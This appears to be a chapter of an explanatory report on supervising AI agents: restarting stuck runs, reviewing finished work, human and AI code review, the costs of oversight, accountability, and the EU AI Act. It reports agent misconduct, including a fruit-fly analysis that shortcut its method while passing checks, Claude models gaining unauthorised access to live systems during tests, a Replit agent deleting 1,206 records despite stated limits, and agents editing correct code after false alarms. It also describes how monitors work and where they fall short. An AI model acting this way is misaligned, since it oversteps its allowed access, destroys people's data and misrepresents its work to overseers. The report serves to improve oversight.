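If the supervisor finds that the run is in trouble, the quickest remedy is to redirect the agent by telling it what is wrong. The agent keeps everything it has learned, but its old reasoning also stays in the context and may lead it back to the same mistake. Some developers have found that such corrections don't work reliably, and newer models often continue a drift that is already in their context.

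Wang and colleagues tested an automatic form of redirection called SWE-PRM, in which a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, checks for typical errors and gives the agent written advice. The share of solved problems rose from 48.2% to 52.4% with the weaker Qwen3.5-9B but fell from 66.6% to 63.4% with Qwen3.6-27B. Wang and colleagues think that advice disrupts the reasoning of a capable agent. Another possible explanation is that the adviser understood the problems no better than the agent did. The researchers also report that a method that undoes faulty steps slightly lowered the success rate in preliminary tests.

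We can learn little from these results about corrections from a person who knows something the agent doesn't. If the manager sees that her agent has adopted the email rule, she can tell it that two restaurants sharing a bookkeeper are separate customers, which it couldn't have worked out by reasoning further. A correction makes most sense when she can name the mistake and the agent hasn't yet done much work that depends on it.

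A cold restart, which begins again from nothing, removes the old reasoning but also discards any good work. Wang and colleagues' alternative, RestartSmart, drops the reasoning but keeps the edits. When FailFast raises an alarm, the agent continues until it has made its next edit and then gone five steps without another, so that the saved changes aren't half finished. A new run then starts with the original code and no memory of the first attempt. It receives the old edits as a package that it can inspect, apply or remove, with a warning that they are unverified and come from a stopped attempt. The researchers considered giving it a written summary instead, but found that summaries tied the new run to the old run's faulty reasoning.

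They tested both kinds of restart with three models. The extra tokens are net of what early stopping saved.

| Agent's model | Target false stop rate | Solved without a monitor | Solved, cold restart | Solved, RestartSmart | Extra tokens, cold restart | Extra tokens, RestartSmart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | 48.2% | 50.8% | 52.2% | 12.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 39.2% |
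| Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 66.6% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 17.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 10% | 62.2% | 64.0% | 65.2% | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | 25% | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% | 9.8% | 36.9% |

The best result was for Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% target. Converting the percentages to counts shows that FailFast stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 114 were failing and 80 would have succeeded. Cold restarts solved 23 of the 114 but failed on 22 of the 80, a net gain of one solution. RestartSmart solved 33 of the 114 and failed on only 7 of the 80, a net gain of 26. Most of its advantage over cold restarts came from recovering runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake, because an agent that had been on the right track could reuse its earlier edits.

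The agent normally solved two thirds of the problems, but a fresh attempt after a correct stop succeeded only 23 times in 114, or about one in five. Many of those problems must have been hard for this agent, and a third attempt would probably have done little better.

RestartSmart doesn't save computing overall. At the 25% target, each additional solution used as many tokens as eight average runs. Wang and colleagues describe the 10% target as more efficient for Qwen3.6-27B, but by the same calculation each additional solution at that target used as many tokens as nine to ten average runs. For Gemma4-31B, the 10% target is clearly better because it produced the same gain with little more than half the extra tokens. They tested only one harness on one collection of problems, and didn't compare RestartSmart with the simpler policy of letting every run finish and repeating those that fail a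 test. With reliable tests, that policy would avoid stopping good runs.

The programmer can still borrow the idea. If the agent has converted half of the web shop sensibly and then got stuck, he can save the changed files, open a new session and tell the agent that they come from an unfinished attempt, which it may use or ignore. He should also limit the number of restarts. If the second run gets stuck at the same place, the task is probably too hard as it stands, and he can convert that part himself.

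A restart only helps with mistakes that the agent might not repeat. If the manager had typed her original eight words and stopped the run when she noticed the email rule, the agent could easily have adopted the same rule in a new run with the same words. Before restarting, she would have needed to add the missing sentence about postal addresses and give the agent a new copy of the customer table, because the first run might already have deleted rows from the old one.

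## Reviewing finished work

Suppose the manager has restarted her run with the full instructions, and the agent finishes by reporting, "Merged 85 duplicate pairs and reran the report. Total sales are unchanged." This could all be true even if the agent merged the wrong customers. She has perhaps 15 minutes to check, so she should start with the checks that could end the review early.

### What to check, and in what order

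She should start with the result and compare it with her own instructions, not with the agent's summary. The table had 6,000 rows, so it should now have 5,915. The two restaurants should still have a row each, and the customer who changed her email address should be on the list of partial matches. If any of this is wrong, she can send the work back without looking further.

Next, she should compare the old and new tables to see what happened to each row, including anything the summary leaves out. She might find, for instance, that the agent had kept the newer customer numbers instead of the older ones, which she couldn't tell from the row count or the sales total. Programmers make such comparisons with a "diff", a list of the lines that a change adds and removes.

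The reviewer should then check the agent's method, because a wrong method can produce a right answer. Passi and Singh report that in the fruit-fly task, the agent picked a fly with a lot of labelled data and in effect copied that fly's values for all the others, instead of averaging each fly's speeds first. Its figures still fell within the permitted tolerance.

A reviewer can catch such a shortcut without reading the log by asking for an intermediate result that the right method has to produce. In the fly task, this would be a table with one average for each fly. If the agent had used a single fly, the table would have one row, or the same numbers in every row. Asking for the table in the original instruction is better than asking afterwards, because an agent that makes it later may calculate it properly but leave the old final figure in place. Asking the agent to explain what it did is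 an even weaker check. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Last, the manager should look for anything the agent touched outside the task, such as other columns in the orders table, the report script, new files or sent emails. This takes a minute because she gave the agent only a copy of the folder and no access to her email. If the agent had worked on a live system, she would need to do this check first, because damage there could keep spreading while she did the other checks.

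### Why the whole record is too long to read

A reviewer could in principle answer all these questions from the trajectory, but that can take a lot of reading. The Magentic-One run on presidents' birthplaces contained 90 messages and 7,230 words. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) reports that the run's answer was wrong (the correct answer was Braintree and Honolulu). A run on a question about a baseball player contained 71 messages and 6,368 words, and its answer was also wrong.

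The researchers gave six people with computer science backgrounds the records of both runs and 15 minutes for each. On average, the readers spent about ten minutes on the messages before changing one to see whether that would fix the run. They already knew the right answer, while an ordinary reviewer doesn't know whether there is an error. Eight other people received a summary of the errors and had half an hour to steer the agents to the right answer, and two of them succeeded.

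At ten minutes a record, reading the records of a dozen such runs would take two hours, even though each question had a one-line answer. An overnight programming run can leave a far longer record, which is useful for looking up where a particular figure came from, but few people will read it in full.

### How silent defects get past people

Most reviewers look at the result and run whatever checks they have. A silent defect is an error in finished work that the available automatic checks don't reveal. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find these defects.

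The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python programming skill as intermediate. Each had a coding agent write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct function, one with a defect that the supplied checks missed, and one with a defect that made the checks fail. Participants could submit the work only after it passed the checks, but the instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

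They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has an outcome. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for resolved ones.

In one task, a function had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Nine of 12 participants resolved this defect. Another function was supposed to merge overlapping class times, but it also merged two classes when one began at the moment the other ended. Only one of 12 participants resolved that defect.

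The researchers traced what participants did in each task. Their counts account for the 43 misses as follows.

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible error, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
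| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In two thirds of the misses, the participant never tested for anything specific to the task. Most of these participants made additional checks, but the results would have been the same with or without the defect.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower reviewing catches more defects, because fixing a defect also takes time. They spent longer on the class times (8.7 minutes on average) than on the refunds (6.1 minutes), but hardly any of them found the error in the class times.

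Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide to whether they had missed a defect than their confidence was. They rated their thoroughness at 4.1 out of 5 for defects they resolved and 3.5 for those they missed. A reviewer who feels sure of the result but knows she checked it less thoroughly than usual should probably check it again.

The resolution rate rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They were no more likely to make additional checks afterwards, but more of those checks were relevant to the task. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but a reviewer who hears about the errors she missed at least learns what to test for.

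A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the paper's counts disagree slightly. Its overall rate for defects after a visible failure implies 14 resolved cases, but these two groups add up to 13. If the missing case belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles. Dissanayake and colleagues rightly treat the effect as only suggestive.

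The 39% overall rate is also a poor guide to other work. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The functions were short, and nobody was going to use them. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to need much effort. People might try harder with their own projects, although they would also have far more code to check. The lack of specific tests seems more likely to carry over to other work, since it doesn't depend on the tasks being short.

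### Four shortcuts and when they fail

Developers who use agents every day don't always review everything. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer read and approved every line because colleagues would ask exactly how the code worked. Others found this impractical because there was too much code and they understood it less well than code they had written themselves. The researchers found four shortcuts that these developers used instead, and regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

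Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan. One looked at the plan and the outcome and didn't care what the agent did in between. This works only if the agent follows the plan. For example, a sound plan for the fruit-fly task could have said "average the speeds across the flies", and a reviewer reading it would not have guessed that the agent would use only one fly.

Passing tests reassured many of the developers that the code was correct. As one argued, nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured every requirement. Few sets of tests are that complete, and every silent defect in the experiment passed the supplied checks. Tests that the agent wrote itself are weaker evidence, since the agent may have built the same misreading of the request into both the tests and the code.

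Skimming quickly reveals things that are missing or obviously out of place. Developers glanced over function names, read the agent's summary of its changes, or had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the program. But skimming misses errors that look like correct work, such as the defect in the class times, which was a single extra character in a comparison.

Finally, developers tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in a language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". This may be the riskiest shortcut, because the reviewer is least able to notice an error. In the experiment, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. For unfamiliar work, the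 reviewer needs either someone who knows the subject or a test with a known answer.

### More work than reviewers can read

These shortcuts become more tempting as agents produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technical director told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

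The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of changes, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved twice as many without comment as before. This pattern suggests that people had a fairly fixed amount of attention for review and that most of the extra work got little of it, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

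He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But these measures count only faults somebody noticed, so they would miss a silent defect until it caused trouble. The study also covers only one company, which gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools. The researchers had no data on production incidents, so they couldn't determine whether lighter review was safe there.

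### A second model as reviewer

The obvious remedy is to have another model review what people can't. The most favourable evidence comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which traced known bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the changes that introduced them. The researchers gave 1,000 of those changes to AI reviewers without telling them there was a bug. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5 in GitHub's Copilot harness, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, did so in 47.7%.

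Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before anyone accepted the change and missed the other half. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs they had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure matters more to someone who already reviews the work, because it shows that a model can find much of what people overlook.

Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on changes from private industrial projects, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The models also did worse on large changes that mixed different kinds of files. They seldom ran the code (Opus 5 did so in about 10% of its steps), and some were misled by a misleading description of the change. The main score counts the bugs a model finds but not its false alarms. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

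In another test, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest AI reviewers detected only about a third of known defects, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, detected 8.1%. The two tests use different bugs, reviewers and scoring, so both results could be right. A team can't assume a 70% catch rate for its own project without first trying the reviewer on bugs it already knows about.

False alarms also do harm, especially if an agent acts on them. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave two models comments from Copilot's code review and one session to address them. Five of the changes under review had no defect. Each model attempted each of these five changes three times, and it edited the code in 12 of its 15 runs. A person should therefore confirm that a reported defect is real before an agent tries to fix it.

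The reviewer's verdict can also contradict its comments. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude models judged corrections that looked plausible but were wrong. In one setting, the small model Haiku accepted 28 wrong corrections but named the defect in 16 of those reviews, so anyone who read only the verdicts would have missed those warnings.

AI reviews may not save people any work. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

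Adding more models may help less than adding a person. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same request and trusted the result more if they agreed. Agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, versus 3.4% for two human reviewers. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. A first AI reviewer can therefore add a good deal to a human review, but a second and third will partly repeat the first.

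### A procedure for work too large to read

Suppose the programmer's overnight run has finished, and the agent has changed 300 files in the web shop. He can't read them all carefully in a morning. With the following procedure, he spends his time where an error would do the most harm. No study has tested it as a whole, but it addresses the failures described above.

1. Before he reads the agent's summary, he writes down the few errors that would do the most harm, such as a wrong price, a lost order, or a customer who can see someone else's details.
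2. He runs the tests that existed before the run and confirms that the agent hasn't altered them. If they fail, he sends the work back.
3. He takes the list of changed files from the software that stores the project's versions, not from the agent. If the task doesn't explain a change, he finds out the reason or undoes it.
4. For each harmful error on his list, he tries a case whose right answer he knows. He might enter an order with a full refund, which should come to zero, and one that exactly reaches the threshold for free delivery.
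5. He reads all the changes to the code that handles prices, orders and logins, then a random sample of the rest.
6. He gives a second model the original request and the changes, without the agent's summary, and asks about the errors on his list. He reads its comments as well as its verdict, and confirms each complaint himself.
7. He searches the record of the run only to answer particular questions, such as why a test failed at first and later passed.

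The random sample is the weakest of these checks. If he reads 30 of the 300 files and finds nothing wrong, nearly one in ten of the files could still be faulty, by the same calculation as for an agent's record of success. A sample will probably reveal a mistake the agent made everywhere, but it will usually miss a single bad file. The known cases in step 4 are a better defence against the errors he fears most.

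Some developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. The programmer can avoid most of this repeated review by saving the version he has reviewed. After a correction, he can compare the new version with the saved one, read only the differences, and repeat the tests and known cases.

If he can't think of a case that would expose a harmful error, he probably doesn't know that part of the shop well enough to approve changes to it, and should ask a colleague who does. If even the important changes are too many to read, he can have the agent split the update into parts, perhaps one each for the catalogue, basket and payment, and accept them one at a time.

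## Judging whether supervision works and is worth its cost

The programmer spends a morning reviewing the web shop and finds three errors. He can't tell from that number alone whether he found most of the errors or only a few. To judge its supervision, an organisation needs a rough idea of how many errors go unnoticed. It can then compare the harm that supervision prevents with the time spent on it.

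### Measuring supervision

The most direct test is to plant known errors and count how many the supervisors catch. A colleague could copy the finished update and add 20 errors, such as an ignored refund, keeping a list so that none reaches the live shop. If the programmer finds 16, he has caught 80%, but with so few errors his true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. The colleague should also include some work without planted errors, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

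The same test gives a rough estimate of how many genuine errors remain. If the programmer found 8 genuine errors along with the 16 planted ones, and he catches both equally often, there were about 10 genuine errors, so about 2 remain. But people catch some kinds of error more often than others. In the experiment on silent defects, the share that participants resolved ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the score depends largely on which errors are planted. Reusing mistakes that agents have made in the firm's own work is more realistic, but it leaves out every kind of mistake nobody has noticed yet. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual.

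An error caught late may already have done its damage, so the organisation should also measure the time between an error and its discovery. This measure leaves out errors that nobody has discovered, so the average can rise when supervision improves. Suppose an agent makes ten errors and people find six of them within an hour. The average time to discovery is under an hour, although four errors remain. If a better check finds those four after three months, the average rises to about five weeks. When the errors are planted, the organisation knows the total and can report what share people found within an hour, a day and a month.

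False stops are harder to count, because nobody knows how a stopped run would have ended. The organisation can estimate this by resuming a random sample of stopped runs in an isolated copy of their environment. Suppose it stopped 40 of 500 runs and resumes 10 of those 40, and 2 succeed. This suggests that about 8 of the 40 would have succeeded. If 340 of the other runs succeeded, the false stop rate is 8 in 348, or 2.3%, though a sample of ten leaves a wide margin of error. The rate also leaves out delays, such as when a run waits all night for an answer and then succeeds. It means little without the catch rate, because a supervisor who never stops a run has a false stop rate of zero.

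Cost per run can be misleading because a cheap run may fail. A better measure is the total cost of computing and people's time for all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of results the organisation accepts. Passi and Singh describe a small experiment in the biology laboratory in which a sparse prompt gave slightly worse results than a detailed one but used fewer tokens. The sparse prompt was cheaper per run, but it could easily be more expensive per accepted result. The total should also include repairs. When an agent finishes 80% of a task, someone has to work out whether the rest is ordinary tidying up or a sign of a deeper mistake.

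Cost per accepted result can still be misleading if reviewers accept bad work. The fruit-fly run, which had the right figures but the wrong method, would have counted as accepted. A careless reviewer also lowers the cost per result by accepting more of them. The organisation should therefore recheck a sample of accepted results later to estimate how many of the rest are wrong.

### What organisations report about their own agents

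Companies have published more about their plans for supervising agents than about how well the supervision works. OpenAI has given some figures for a monitor that reads the work of coding agents used inside the company. According to SecurityBrief, the monitor had covered tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, and no real conversation triggered the most severe one. Many of the 1,000 were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, similar to planted errors. The alert count leaves out the tests that the monitor missed, so it doesn't show what share the monitor caught.

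OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees independently reported, and some that they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison doesn't cover problems that both they and the monitor missed. The monitor reviewed interactions after they happened, and would have to become faster before it could check actions in advance.

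Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately run without their safeguards against hacking, and a misconfigured test environment gave them access to the internet. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, cites Anthropic's own account that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Keeping records evidently wasn't enough for prompt discovery, since Anthropic reviewed them only after another company's incident gave it a reason to.

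Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. This is a good test because the correct result is known in advance, so an agent that reports success must have broken the rules or lied.

Most of the other changes are stated policy. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic was temporarily moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, writing new rules for outside testers, and planning an independent review with METR. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) adds real-time monitoring to the list. These measures may well help, but the number of engineers doesn't show how quickly Anthropic would now find such an incident.

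Other organisations may be supervising less. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports a JumpCloud survey in which the share of organisations that required a person to review high-risk AI actions in advance fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share that let agents take such actions alone rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud sells tools for controlling access to company systems, so it has an interest in alarming readers. The survey also measures what organisations require, not how well the reviews work, and dropping a review that approves nearly everything may do little harm.

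### An account of 100 runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 similar tasks. Seventy runs succeed at $4 each and 30 fail at $10 each. Computing costs $580 in total, or $8.29 per successful run, and failed runs account for $300 of that total.

If a person earning $60 an hour supervises each run for half an hour, the supervision costs $3,000, or $1,500 at a quarter of an hour per run. The table unrealistically favours this person by assuming that she recognises every failing run before it has used any computing and never stops a good one. The last row shows an automatic monitor that costs 1% as much as the agent's computing. It stops half of the failing runs and 5% of the good ones, always halfway through. These figures exclude the cost of people's time checking the finished work.

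| | Computing | Supervision | Successful runs | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | $580 | $0 | 70 | $8.29 |
| A person, 15 minutes per run | $280 | $1,500 | 70 | $25.43 |
| A person, 30 minutes per run | $280 | $3,000 | 70 | $46.86 |
| Automatic early stopping | $498 | $6 | 66 or 67 | $7.58 |

Even perfect supervision saves only $300, a fifth of the cost of the shorter option and a tenth of the longer one. At these prices, saved computing can't justify close watching. (The last column also depends on honest counting. If a careless reviewer accepted ten of the failed runs, the cost per accepted result in the first row would fall to $7.25.)

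Close watching can pay for itself through computing alone if runs are expensive enough. Let h be the cost of supervision per run, p the share of runs that fail, and s the share of spending on failed runs that supervision avoids. The two sides balance when a failed run costs

h / (p × s)

At a quarter of an hour of supervision per run, h is $15. If p is 0.3, a perfect supervisor (s = 1) breaks even when a failed run costs $50, and one who avoids half the spending breaks even at $100. At half an hour per run, the figures are $100 and $200. However, a $100 run probably lasts much longer than a $10 run, so a quarter of an hour would cover less of it, and the supervisor would have to spend that time on a few well-chosen checks.

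Supervision becomes worth its cost much sooner when it also prevents damage. Suppose a quarter of an hour of supervision per run stops 15 of the 30 failing runs halfway and no good ones. It saves $75 in computing, so to break even it has to prevent $1,425 in damage, or $95 for each run it stops. That is about an hour and a half of work at $60 an hour. If the manager's firm would need an afternoon to separate wrongly merged customers and correct the report, supervision is worth paying for even though the run cost only a few dollars.

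The $95 is an average over all the failures the supervisor stops, including harmless ones. If tests at the end would have caught nine out of ten of those failures anyway, the remaining ones have to cause an average of $950 in damage each. The library update therefore needs little supervision, while a mailing to 6,000 customers needs a good deal. If a correction during the run turns a failure into a success, the value of that result also counts towards the $95.

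Extra supervision can cost more than it saves. Suppose another 15 minutes of supervision per run catches six more failing runs, costs another $1,500 and saves $30 in computing. It breaks even only if each of those six failures would have caused $245 in damage. A firm whose failures cause $150 in damage each should pay for only the first 15 minutes.

McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* that oversight should cost a little at the start and save a lot later. When people watch runs like these, nearly all of that saving has to come from the damage they prevent.

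Automatic early stopping is the only option in the table that lowers the cost per successful run. But it saves only $76 after paying for the monitor and loses three or four successes, so the firm saves about $22 for each success lost. The monitor stops 18 or 19 runs in all, and having a person look at each for five minutes to rescue the good ones would cost over $90, more than the monitor saves.

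The monitor is more useful for deciding which runs a person should look at. If she spends 15 minutes on each run that raises an alarm, and none on the others, the checks cost about $280 instead of $1,500. If she recognises all 15 failing runs among them, the checks break even when each would otherwise have caused about $14 in damage, after counting the saving in computing. If she recognises only half of the 15, the break-even damage rises to $33 for each one she recognises, still about a third of the $95 for watching every run. Half of all failing runs raise no alarm, so this approach works best where a final check can catch them.

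### Who answers for what gets through

Any human supervisor will miss some failures. Passi and Singh argue that users then take the blame for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. They borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the user absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though other people shaped what the system did.

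Their argument starts from how companies describe agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control", because the agent asks permission before important actions and they can interrupt it. But the agent's builder decides what users can see and restrict, and the users' employer decides how much time they have. Suppose the manager's employer told her to process 40 customer lists a day. She would approve each merge in her own name with a few minutes to look at it, and the record would show that a responsible person had agreed.

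Passi and Singh want builders to make it easy for users to trace part of the output back to the steps that produced it, for instance by clicking on that part. Builders should also explain what each control does and when to use it, and fit the information to the user. An expert on a high-stakes task may need the detailed record, while a novice may do better with alerts and a simple summary.

They ask more of deployers, the organisations that put agents to work. Before adopting an agent, an organisation should secure access to the records it would need after an incident and the right to an independent review. Its definition of an incident should cover wrong methods as well as security breaches. It should name who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or demand a new run, and give those people the time, training and staff to do so. Individual checks should be part of a larger system in which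 teams have review practices and a way to raise problems, and the organisation audits the whole system.

These recommendations follow sensibly from what Passi and Singh observed, but the two researchers don't report testing them. Their laboratory cases show how hard it is to oversee an agent. None of the cases involves a user taking the blame, so the cases can't show how often that happens.

There is also a good case for keeping responsibility with whoever delegates. The manager chose the task, gave the agent its access and benefits from the result. The agent's builder could not have known that two of her customers share a bookkeeper. If the builder, the employer and the user share responsibility, each may expect the others to check. A customer who receives the wrong delivery also needs one person to put it right. Accountability can also improve checking, as with the developer who read every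 line because colleagues would ask him how the code worked.

James Crowley of the consulting firm Accenture told Fortune (2026) that his company prefers "humans in the lead, not in the loop", and Fortune warns that errors can multiply if nobody consciously takes the lead. Similarly, Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that the European Commission's guidelines on labelling AI content treat an organisation as the deployer of a system if it takes responsibility for deciding to use the system and how to use it, even if it has no technical control over it.

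An incident with the programming agent Replit shows where this argument no longer holds. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, recounts how an entrepreneur set limits for the agent and wrote the most important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. The entrepreneur might have protected himself by giving it only a copy of the data, as the manager did. But he had stated the limits clearly, and whether the agent could break them depended on how Replit had built it.

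Each party should be responsible for the failures it had the power to prevent. A manager who uses an agent is responsible for her instructions, the access she grants it and how she uses the result. Her employer is responsible for giving her the time and training to check that result, and the agent's builder is responsible for making sure that its limits hold and its records are readable. The employer should answer to customers for any failure, since it chose to use the agent. It can then settle the matter with the builder, but it shouldn't blame an employee who had too little time to check the result.

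### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duties similarly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 (as amended to 27 July 2026, from the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

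The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

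The requirement to stop in a safe state is demanding because an agent can halt partway through a change, such as after deleting customer rows but before moving their orders. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These requirements resemble Passi and Singh's four conditions, but they put the first duty on the provider instead of the user. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The article doesn't mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their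 own resources. The EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose models is more explicit about resources. People responsible for managing the most serious risks must receive staff, money, information and computing, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so wasted computing is outside its purpose. Neither article sets a catch rate or a maximum time to discovery. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume that is enough. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, argues that the Act's view of oversight relies on doubtful assumptions about people's judgement and what they are in a position to know. The finding that professional testers refused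 only 13.6% of dangerous commands gives that doubt some support. A company would have far better evidence than a chart if it had planted errors and counted how many were caught.

Most coding and office agents probably fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, assessing creditworthiness or deciding who gets into a school, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would be covered. Merging customer records and updating a web shop don't meet either condition. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, states in its recitals that a system meant only for automation, convenience or efficiency has no safety function.

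General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, start from the purpose the provider describes. If a provider advertises an agent for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent can count as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A firm that turns an ordinary agent into a tool for screening applicants may take on the provider's duties.

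Splitting the work among agents doesn't avoid the rules either. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the draft treats agents that supply data to a decision-making system as part of the same system. Arthur Cox, another law firm, says human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems, so adding it doesn't take a system out of that category.

None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. They were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. Systems already on the market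 by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Providers of agents often replace the underlying model, so whether the rules cover an existing agent may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.
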